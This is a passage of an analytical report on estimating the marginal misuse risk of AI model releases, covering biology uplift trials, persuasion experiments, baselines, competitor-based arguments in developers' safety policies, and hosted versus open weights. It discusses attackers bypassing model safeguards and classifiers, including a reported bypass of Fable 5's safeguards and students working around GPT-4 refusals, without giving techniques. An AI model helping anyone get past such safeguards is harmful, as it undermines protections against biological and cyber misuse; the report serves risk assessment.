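The 41% is an upper estimate for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. With only 29 people, the 95% interval is wide, about 26% to 59%. Determining whether AI made people's choices better or worse would require the same analysis of the control group. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the reanalysis shows how unreliable that measure was.

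Still, this is good evidence that many people failed before manual skill could matter. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A new trial might therefore find a larger gain, but this prediction is based on tests of the models' advice. Confirming it would require giving the newer models to novices in a laboratory.

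Participants may also not have used the models effectively. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. METR points out that the trial could therefore underestimate what more practised users would achieve.

Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because struggling participants may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use. The estimate is also imprecise. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

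**Choice of tasks.** Participants in the written study answered separate questions, so a mistake on one didn't prevent a correct answer to the next, whereas an early mistake in the laboratory could ruin everything that followed. The written tests also consisted largely of the kind of question on which models were already outscoring experts. For both reasons, we would expect a larger gain on the written tests even if laboratory work required no manual skill.

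Of these explanations, bad advice has the most direct support, at least for DNA assembly. The structure of the tasks must also account for part of the gap. The contributions of manual skill and elicitation are harder to estimate because nobody varied them at random. Researchers could investigate further by giving a random half of each group a correct, checked plan. If AI still helped people who had the plan, it would be helping with the work itself. If the plan raised success rates much more than AI did, the quality of the models' advice would be the main limit. To test elicitation, researchers could give a random half of the AI group several weeks of training in using the models.

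### Measuring the effect on the target

Persuasion studies can measure the effect on the targets themselves, because the participants can be the targets, whereas no researcher can follow a biological attack through to its victims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three such persuasion experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The researchers used 19 language models to try to change participants' views on 707 political issues, and measured how much those views changed.

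Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These changes mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to each person, but they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. A test of an ordinary chatbot could therefore badly underestimate how persuasive a determined propagandist might make the same model.

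This outcome is much closer to harm than a written plan, but the experiments don't measure uplift as the biology trials do. They randomized the targets and included no human propagandist whose performance could improve. Someone running a campaign without AI could still buy advertisements, write leaflets or hire people to argue online. To estimate what AI adds, researchers would have to compare it with those alternatives on the same budget.

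Participants in an experiment have also agreed to have a conversation, which most targets of a real campaign have not. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only one target in a hundred is willing to have it. The average shift across all targets is then 0.1 points. If half of the targets read a leaflet that moves its readers by 1 point, the average shift would be 0.5 points, five times as large.

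## What one more release adds to the models already available

The marginal effect of a release on the success rate is p(all) − p(existing), the rate with the new model added to everything available minus the rate without it. The amount of harm also depends on how many people try. If people would make n(all) attempts a year after the release and n(existing) without it, the release adds

n(all) × p(all) − n(existing) × p(existing)

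successes a year. In the invented example of five attempts a year, a release that raised the success rate from 14% to 15% added 0.05 successes. If it also prompts a sixth attempt, it adds 0.20 (6 × 0.15 − 5 × 0.14), and three quarters of that comes from the extra attempt. Trials can't detect this, because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task. The marginal effect can also be negative, for example if a new model helps defenders fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

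### From open models to single releases

This way of thinking about AI misuse owes much to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know what risk open models, whose weights anyone can download, add to existing technologies. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

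1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time, including work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, was not enough to characterise the marginal risk. They also found that researchers disagreed partly because their studies covered different steps under different assumptions. For example, one researcher might show that a model gives out dangerous information, and another that a search engine does too, without either measuring the difference.

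Their framework treats open models as a class. Developers now apply the same reasoning to single releases, which can give a different answer. A class of models can add a lot of risk even when each model in it adds almost nothing, because people could use the others instead.

OpenAI made such a comparison for gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how capable the model could be, in the worst case, at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" threshold in both fields. It might slightly increase the biology capabilities available from open models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

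The comparison with o3 indicates how dangerous gpt-oss was, but not what its release would add for someone who wanted a model to keep and modify, because nobody could download o3. The comparison with other open models comes much closer to estimating that marginal effect, but it only compares what the models can do, not how many more people would succeed in doing harm.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes testing open models more heavily the more capable they are relative to the best closed models. Releases that exceed the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring, while those well below it would get a lighter check. This could go wrong if the best closed models are far ahead and well guarded. An open model could then get the lighter check despite being far better than any other open model, and its release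 would greatly increase what people can do without safeguards. The best existing open model would be a more relevant baseline for measuring that increase. The paper notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any such baseline.

### Comparing with 2023 or with today

Developers can measure the risk a model adds relative to the world before capable AI or to today's world, where capable AI is already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

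The two are related by simple arithmetic. Let p(0) be the success rate before capable AI, and p(1), p(2) and so on the rates after each release. Then

p(n) − p(0) = [p(1) − p(0)] + [p(2) − p(1)] + … + [p(n) − p(n−1)].

A pooled-access trial, which compares people who can use all the available models with people who have only the internet, estimates the total effect of those models. The marginal effect of the latest release is only what it adds to the earlier ones. For the first capable model, the two effects were the same, so a trial with an internet-only control group estimated both. After dozens of releases, the marginal effect may be a tiny part of the total.

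An internet-only control group also becomes less realistic as AI spreads into everyday tools. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested giving participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and offering an amnesty after the study to people who admit to cheating. These measures help keep AI out of the control group, but they don't make the group more realistic, because a real attacker would have no reason to avoid AI.

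Internet-only control groups also don't recreate the conditions of 2023. AI-written web pages can help the control group, which would make the measured effect of AI smaller. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because people used to asking a chatbot may be worse at searching for themselves than people were in 2023. A trial whose only control group is an internet group can't measure the size of either bias.

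Dropping the older baseline would be a mistake, though. One of Paskov's interviewees warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually moving reference point hides a large change in what people can do. Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says a fixed historical standard is consistent but could hold back a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Researchers don't have to choose one baseline for measurement, because a large enough trial can include both comparison groups.

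### The argument that others already offer this

If people can get the same help elsewhere, a release seems to add nothing. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration the company reviewed used the bypass to find a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass.

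Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. **Equal ability.** The existing models help at least as much with every step of the harm, and the new model adds nothing when people use it alongside them.
2. **Equal access.** Everyone who would misuse the new model knows about a suitable alternative and can use it just as easily.
3. **Equal safeguards.** The alternative's safeguards are no harder to get past.
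4. **Permanence.** The alternative will stay available for as long as the new model would.

If all four are true, and the release doesn't prompt more people to try, the marginal effect is zero. Each of them can fail.

Anthropic's evidence that other models are equally able covers only the vulnerabilities in the demonstration, so Fable 5 might still find harder ones that they would miss. Developers generally know little about their rivals' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues also think two risky models would probably be more useful together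 than one.

A new model can help attackers even if it is no more capable than one already available, because some attackers may not know about the older model. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time with a capable model and 10% without one, and only 30% of them know that a capable model already exists. Their overall success rate is 13% (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%). If a company then releases an equally capable model that all of them hear about, the rate rises by 7 percentage points to 20%. A release could have a similar effect if the existing model requires expensive hardware or technical skill to run.

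A developer can easily misjudge a rival's safeguards too, because companies keep some of them secret and an outsider may not notice the rest. A developer that underestimates those safeguards will wrongly conclude that the dangerous help is already available.

Assuming that other models will stay available raises a different problem, because two developers can each defend their own model by pointing to the other's. Suppose that either model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and that having both is no better than having one. Withdrawing only one would leave the rate at 20%, so each model has a marginal effect of zero. Withdrawing both would lower the rate by 10 points. If each developer assumes the other's model will stay available, neither has a reason to withdraw its own.

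Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who became ill after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Similarly, a marginal effect of zero can correctly describe one developer's decision, but it doesn't mean that the developer's model is harmless.

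### How small additions accumulate

Imagine ten releases, each of which multiplies the success rate by 1.15 compared with everything available just before it. Together they multiply it by

1.15^10 ≈ 4.05.

If 2% of attempts succeeded before the first release, about 8.1% succeed after the tenth. A rule that blocked any release with a marginal increase of more than 20% would have allowed all ten.

The individual steps would also be almost impossible to detect. A trial would need about 37,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the first release, a rise from 2% to 2.3%. It would need only about 200 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 8.1%. This difference is a practical reason to keep measuring against the old baseline.

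To keep the success rate from more than doubling over ten releases, developers could let each one raise it by only about 7% (2^(1/10) ≈ 1.07). But nobody knows in advance how many releases there will be, so a limit on each release can't guarantee a limit on the total, and someone also has to monitor the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

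The fourfold figure holds only if each increase is measured against the models already available. If researchers had compared each of the ten models with the internet alone and found a 15% gain every time, the models might all provide the same help, and the total gain could be just 15%. Success rates also can't keep growing by 15%, because they can't exceed 100%. If better defences cut the success rate by 13% after each release, they would cancel the increases.

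Williams and colleagues mention a similar principle in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones. A new train usually replaces an old one, so its risk replaces the old risk, but people can use a new AI model together with the old ones. A series of acceptable increases in risk can therefore produce an unacceptable total.

### Would it help if one developer held back?

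The same numbers support the opposite argument. If one of the ten developers abstains and the other nine release their models, the final success rate is 7.0% instead of 8.1%, so that company has given up its product to reduce successful attacks by 13%. If a rival releases a similar model a few months later, the company has only delayed the increase. No single developer can prevent most of the fourfold rise that all ten could have prevented by abstaining together.

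Anthropic uses a version of this argument to explain why it changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

*Marginal Risk is BS*, an online essay, calls this kind of reasoning an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Its example is a badly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and the question is whether the existence of other such laboratories should make any difference. A correct marginal analysis would not excuse the laboratory. If ten others each carry the same independent risk, adding this one raises the monthly chance of at least one pandemic starting from 9.6% to 10.5%. The increase is nearly a full percentage point because an accident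 in one laboratory is not a substitute for an accident in another. Two AI models that would give an attacker the same help can be substitutes, so the analogy fits accidents better than misuse.

In the discussion of *Marginal Risk is BS*, one participant argued that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. Another disagreed, giving the example of three developers who each independently have an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The total chance would then be 99.2%, and removing one developer would lower it only to 96%. If each had a 1% chance, removing one would lower the total from about 3% to 2%, a reduction of about a third. One developer's restraint therefore reduces the total risk by a smaller proportion when the others are already very dangerous.

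These calculations assume that developers don't influence one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that responsible practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If one developer's decision not to release a model leads one other developer to do the same, the final success rate in the invented example falls to 6.1%, a reduction of 24% instead of 13%. A release could also have the opposite effect if it pressures rivals to hurry.

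Amodei has an obvious interest in this view, and an anecdote about recruitment doesn't show how rivals would respond to a delayed product. Better evidence may come soon, because on November 30, 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). If other developers also slow down, researchers will still have to work out whether Anthropic's pause was the reason.

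### What developers' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The table lists the versions they examined.

| Developer | How the policy took other models into account |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
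| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Could adjust security levels if public models with weaker security had similar abilities |
| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
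| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

If we read Meta's definition literally, two models that can each enable the same catastrophe both fail to count as critical, because the catastrophe would still occur if either one were unavailable. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could use its clause only after rigorously confirming that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and judging that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

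Keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits how far OpenAI could weaken them, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. If the least careful developer has very weak safeguards, several others could each reduce theirs to slightly above that level, leaving the industry much less careful than before. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The requirement not to increase overall risk is meant to prevent it, but to apply that requirement, a developer has to estimate how much risk weakening its own safeguards would add, and it usually lacks the data to do so.

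Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", and the broader clause in the table followed in 2024. Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* how the old policy combined required safeguards with a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the 2026 rewrite, accepts that Anthropic had given the impression that it was committed to pausing regardless of what others did, although the text had always allowed for revisions if rivals made no similar commitments.

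Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and goes ahead partly on the argument that its own release adds little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

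That promise is a safeguard against the accumulation problem, because readers can see the total as well as the latest addition. The weak point is the policy's definition of marginal risk analysis, which refers to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. The analysis should also establish whether those risks are unavoidable, since governments can restrict models and developers can withdraw them.

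The policy also makes commitments for more favourable situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads on highly capable models, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

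### Hosted models and open weights

How long a released model stays available matters as much as how much it adds at first. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can reliably take back every copy, and users can remove the safeguards.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly a hosted model can become unavailable. Anthropic received the US government's directive on June 12, 2026, three days after the models launched (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The directive covered only foreign nationals, but the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic called the action disproportionate. Less than three weeks later, the government cleared the models after a cybersecurity review and access resumed (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude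 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

The case also shows why the permanence premise matters. Suppose another developer had published an equally capable open model on June 11 and justified it by pointing to Fable 5. Fable 5 was gone by the next evening, but the open model would still have been available. The availability of a hosted model is therefore a poor justification for an open release, even if the two models have equal abilities and safeguards on the day of release.

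We can compare hosting a model with publishing its weights by adding up the marginal effect over time. Suppose a release adds 0.05 successful attacks a year. If the developer hosts the model, notices the misuse and withdraws the model after a month, the expected total is about 0.004. If the developer publishes the weights, and equally useful models would have become available two years later anyway, the expected total is 0.1, or 24 times as much. The calculation favours hosting only if somebody notices the misuse. Withdrawal also can't take back a plan or software that an attacker has already obtained.

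The effect of an open release can change after the developer has measured it. It grows if people find better ways to use the model or combine it with new tools, and shrinks when better models become available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore warns that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm may follow. A developer that is unsure can host the model first and publish the weights later, since it can't take the weights back once they are published.

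An open release also permanently raises the baseline for later decisions. If it increases p(existing) from 14% to 15%, a model that would have added 1 percentage point before may now add nothing, so releasing it looks safer even though the model is no less dangerous.

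## Which users and which safeguards a result applies to

Every success rate, such as p(existing) or p(all), is an average over particular people using particular versions of the models. If the people who would misuse a release differ from a trial's participants, or get a version with different safeguards, the trial's estimate may be wrong for them.

For a population made up of novices and experts, the average gain from a model is

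w(novices) × gain(novices) + w(experts) × gain(experts),

where each w is that group's share of the population. A trial estimates this average for the mix of people it recruited. Since researchers can't recruit terrorists, *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, they have to assume which of an attacker's characteristics matter most and find participants who share them.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants had up to five hours to write answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the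 answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale without knowing which came from participants with GPT-4.

GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It also raised completeness scores, by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the size of the gains is now of historical interest, but the study still illustrates how hard it is to compare two kinds of user.

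The experts' larger gains may be due to the model they used, not just their expertise. OpenAI gave them a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused.

| Gain in accuracy | GPT-4 with refusals | GPT-4 without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | not tested |
| Experts | not tested | 0.88 |

The experts' larger gain could come from their expertise, from their use of a research version of GPT-4 that rarely refused requests, or from both. About 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 contained a refusal or a technical error that looked like one, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent a fair amount of time trying to work around the safeguards. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have needed to test students with the research version or experts with the standard one.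 It withheld the research version from students for security reasons.

About half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, and it declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

Even without these problems, the study was too small to compare the two gains reliably. Assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the 0.63-point difference between the gains runs from about −0.5 to 1.8. Comparing the gains of two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many people as estimating the average gain with the same precision.

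### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about whether novices or experts matter more. The case for studying novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths if they thought they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. If all 300 make one attempt and a model raises a novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, that adds 0.3 expected successes. Raising the experts' chance from zero to 100% would add only 0.2.

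The conclusion depends on how much novices gain. If their success rate rises by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, they add only 0.03 successes, the same number that a 15-point gain among experts would add. If novices gain nothing, all the added successes come from experts. No existing trial is precise enough to distinguish between these values. In the Active Site trial, for example, the interval for the difference in success rates was almost 17 points wide.

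The main reason to study experts is that a model is likely to help them do harm before it can help novices, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. A developer that waits for novices to succeed may learn of the danger too late. Some past attackers were also well trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior researcher at an American army biodefence laboratory.

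However, experts can already do more without AI, so they may have less to gain. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting rather than basic competence. They think people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. If so, the largest gains would be among people with intermediate expertise, and a trial that compared only complete novices with leading specialists would miss them.

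Chan and colleagues also distinguish between lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states, and recommend reporting uplift separately for each relevant group. A state may gain little beyond what it can already do, but a small improvement could matter more when the state also has specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Studying experts probably gives better early warning, while estimating the expected number of attacks requires knowing how much both groups gain and roughly how many people in each would try. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for each concern. The first, described earlier, covers people with basic technical backgrounds. The second covers novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A trial on novices provides direct evidence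 only about the first threshold.

### What the 2026 evidence on experts shows

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 support the idea that expertise helps people get more from a model. In the chemistry tests, the model did better on scientific tasks when the person using it had more expertise. It presented invented figures as confidently as figures from a source, and users could tell them apart only by recalculating them, which a trained chemist can do but a novice usually can't. Biologists who tested the model said it increased the speed and breadth of expert research, though its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them.

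The crop-disease exercise with generalists and specialists suggested that deep knowledge of the exact subject may matter less than general scientific training. But all the biologists had PhDs, and each worked with an expert in using language models, so the result isn't evidence that an untrained person would have done as well.

Most of this evidence is experts' opinions or written plans, including the evidence from Anthropic's small trials with PhD biologists. Anthropic says it could not test the model's biological designs experimentally before launch. No published randomized trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. The participants in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* were novices, and the paper mentions PhD students only as a group that future trials could include.

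Some demonstrations have involved trained people. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, an AI system for planning gene-editing experiments, which junior researchers used successfully in the laboratory. Anthropic says that its protein-design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. These results make it plausible that AI helps experts substantially, but without a randomized comparison they can't show how much.

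METR argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because they will be much harder to run than trials with novices. Teams of experts are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define, and dangerous research needs closer oversight. Experts also vary widely. A postdoctoral researcher and a professor with twenty years in virology might both qualify, and in a small trial, chance differences between the groups could hide the effect of AI.

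Researchers can reduce this problem by having every expert work both with AI and without it, as some of the novices did in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. If experts' scores on two comparable tasks correlate at 0.7, about 15 experts give the same precision as 100 experts split into two groups (100 × (1 − 0.7) ÷ 2). But it is hard to match two laboratory tasks for difficulty.

### When an average hides the most successful users

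An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a model doesn't change the chance of success for 98% of its users but raises it from zero to 50% for the other 2%, the average success rate rises by only one percentage point (0.02 × 50). Among 1,000 users who each make one attempt, that is about ten extra successes.

A trial with 75 people in each group, about the size of Active Site's, would almost certainly miss this effect. The group with AI would contain 1.5 susceptible people on average, with a 22% chance of containing none (0.98^75). The chance that nobody in the group succeeds is 47% (0.99^75). Even with a lenient one-sided test, the result would be statistically significant only if at least five people with AI succeeded, and that would happen in about one in a thousand trials.

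A larger trial would need almost 800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If researchers could identify the susceptible 2% in advance and recruit only them, 12 people per group would be enough. It is therefore worth finding out which characteristics make someone unusually good at using AI for the task, and recruiting people who have them. The result would apply only to people like them, so researchers would also need to estimate how common they are among likely attackers.

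Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than on average effects. Reporting the number of very good results alongside the mean can help. OpenAI did this in its 2024 study by counting participants who scored at least 8 out of 10. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences weren't statistically significant.

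OpenAI also questioned whether the usual significance tests suit this kind of work. These tests mainly limit false alarms, but missing a real danger may be much more harmful. If a model raises scores by half a standard deviation and a trial has 25 people in each group, researchers who accept a 5% risk of a false alarm have about a 54% chance of detecting the effect. Accepting a 20% risk raises that chance to about 82%. This seems a sensible trade when an alarm leads to a further test, but less so when it leads to cancelling a release. Accepting more false alarms wouldn't help researchers find the susceptible 2%, because 75 people are too few to include enough of them.

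### Present skill and future skill

The people who get the most from a model today may also show what ordinary users will be able to do with AI in a few years. One of Paskov's interviewees wanted studies to distinguish present from future skill. Another expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

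The gain from using a model could grow a lot as users become more practised, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose 8% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, while 10% of inexperienced users and 30% of practised users succeed with a particular model. If a fifth of users are practised today, the average success rate with the model is 14%, a gain of 6 percentage points. If four fifths are practised in three years' time, the average will be 26%, a gain of 18 points.

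This calculation assumes that success with the internet alone stays at 8% and that practice causes the higher success rate. If more able people are also more likely to practise, the future gain will be smaller. The 2024 OpenAI study found no relationship between participants' earlier use of language models and their accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out.

Better tools could have a similar effect. METR points out that other companies may need months to build software and techniques that make a new model more useful. A trial that gives participants only a chat window would not measure that improvement. Researchers can better approximate future use by pairing participants with expert users of language models, as Anthropic did in some of its exercises. But this measures the pair's performance, and a lone attacker may never become as good at using the model as the expert.

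Users' future skill matters most for open-weight models, because people can keep using them for years. Developers usually replace a hosted model before its users have practised that long. Those users' skills will carry over to the next model, though, so part of the gain in a later trial may come from more practised users rather than the newer model.

### Safeguards off, or as released

A trial's result also depends on which version of the model participants get. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, as do the 5.1 models that followed them. Fable 5, the public version, has separate AI systems called classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards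 lifted and is available only to vetted users.

Anthropic ran its human trials on a version without safeguards, as it did in 2025, rather than on either product. It expected this version to be about as capable in dangerous areas as the final model. The resulting estimate is the right one for deciding whether a model needs strong safeguards, or for judging the release of open weights, whose safeguards users can remove, but not for judging the effect of releasing Fable 5.

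To get from one to the other, let b be the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. Let p(off) be the success rate with safeguards off, and p(fallback) the rate for people whose dangerous requests go to the older model. The success rate with the released product is then

p(released) = b × p(off) + (1 − b) × p(fallback).

Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time with the internet alone, 12% with the fallback model and 20% with the unrestricted one. If 5% of them get past the safeguards and the rest use the fallback model, 12.4% succeed with the released product. The gain over the internet alone is 10 points with safeguards off, but 2.4 points with the released product.

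The formula can seriously underestimate the risk because it multiplies an average gain by an average bypass rate, and the people who get past the safeguards may well be the most skilled attackers. In one hypothetical case, a tenth of attackers are skilled and succeed 65% of the time with the unrestricted model and 30% with the fallback. The rest succeed 15% and 10% of the time, so the averages are still 20% and 12%. If the 5% of attackers who get past the safeguards are all skilled, the overall success rate is 13.75%. Bypassing the safeguards then adds 1.75 percentage points, compared with the 0.4 that the formula gives.

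How often safeguards fail depends on the attacker. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every bypass, and aims to make bypassing safeguards slow and difficult enough that it can notice misuse before it spreads. It also thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The safeguards-off estimate may be more relevant for such a state, while the as-released estimate is probably more relevant for most lone novices.

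### A product that changed while its model stayed the same

An as-released estimate can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, Claude Opus 5 had also replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model.

| Version | Everyday health question | Virology research question |
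|---|---|---|
| Trial version, safeguards off | New model answers | New model answers |
| Fable 5 in June 2026 | Usually Opus 4.8 | Usually Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 from August 2026 | Usually Fable 5 | Usually Opus 5 |

A trial of Fable 5 as released in June would have estimated the effect of a product that no longer existed by mid-August. The safeguards-off estimate would still apply, because the weights were the same. The fallback model also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 was already capable, scoring 47% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 56% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 is probably stronger, since it matched Mythos 5 on some automated tests, and a stronger fallback could raise p(fallback) even if the classifier caught the same dangerous requests as before.

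The 85% figure doesn't measure a change in risk, because nearly all biology questions are harmless and the number of fallbacks depends almost entirely on how the classifier treats them. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, the figure would be practically the same whether the new classifier caught all of the malicious requests or none. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but estimating risk would require knowing how often it misses such research.

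In the same announcement, Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", and offers this as the reason for blocking so many biology questions. The statement makes sense as a description of the underlying model's abilities rather than of the public product.

Anthropic also gives some professionals more access than the public. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers vetted users models with looser restrictions on biology, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use that newer model through such programmes. Experts therefore often get fewer safeguards than novices, as they did in OpenAI's 2024 study. A trial of vetted biologists using the less restricted version would estimate its effect on a group that has access to it. But the main danger from that group is an insider, and Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass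 verification and monitoring. An expert outside the programme would have to use the public version or get past its safeguards, and a trial of vetted users wouldn't measure how often such people succeed.

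## Harm in the world: what can be observed and what must be modelled

The extra harm that a release causes depends on how often incidents happen and how much damage each one does. For one kind of harm, such as fraud against companies, let f be the number of incidents a year and s the average damage per incident. The extra harm is

f(release) × s(release) − f(no release) × s(no release).

Suppose that fraudsters would take $1 million each from 100 companies a year without the model, and $1.2 million each from 110 companies with it. The model then adds $32 million a year. More frequent fraud accounts for $10 million of that, larger losses per company for $20 million, and the combination of the two for the last $2 million. A trial can assign some people to each condition, but the world as a whole can be observed only with the model or without it, not both.

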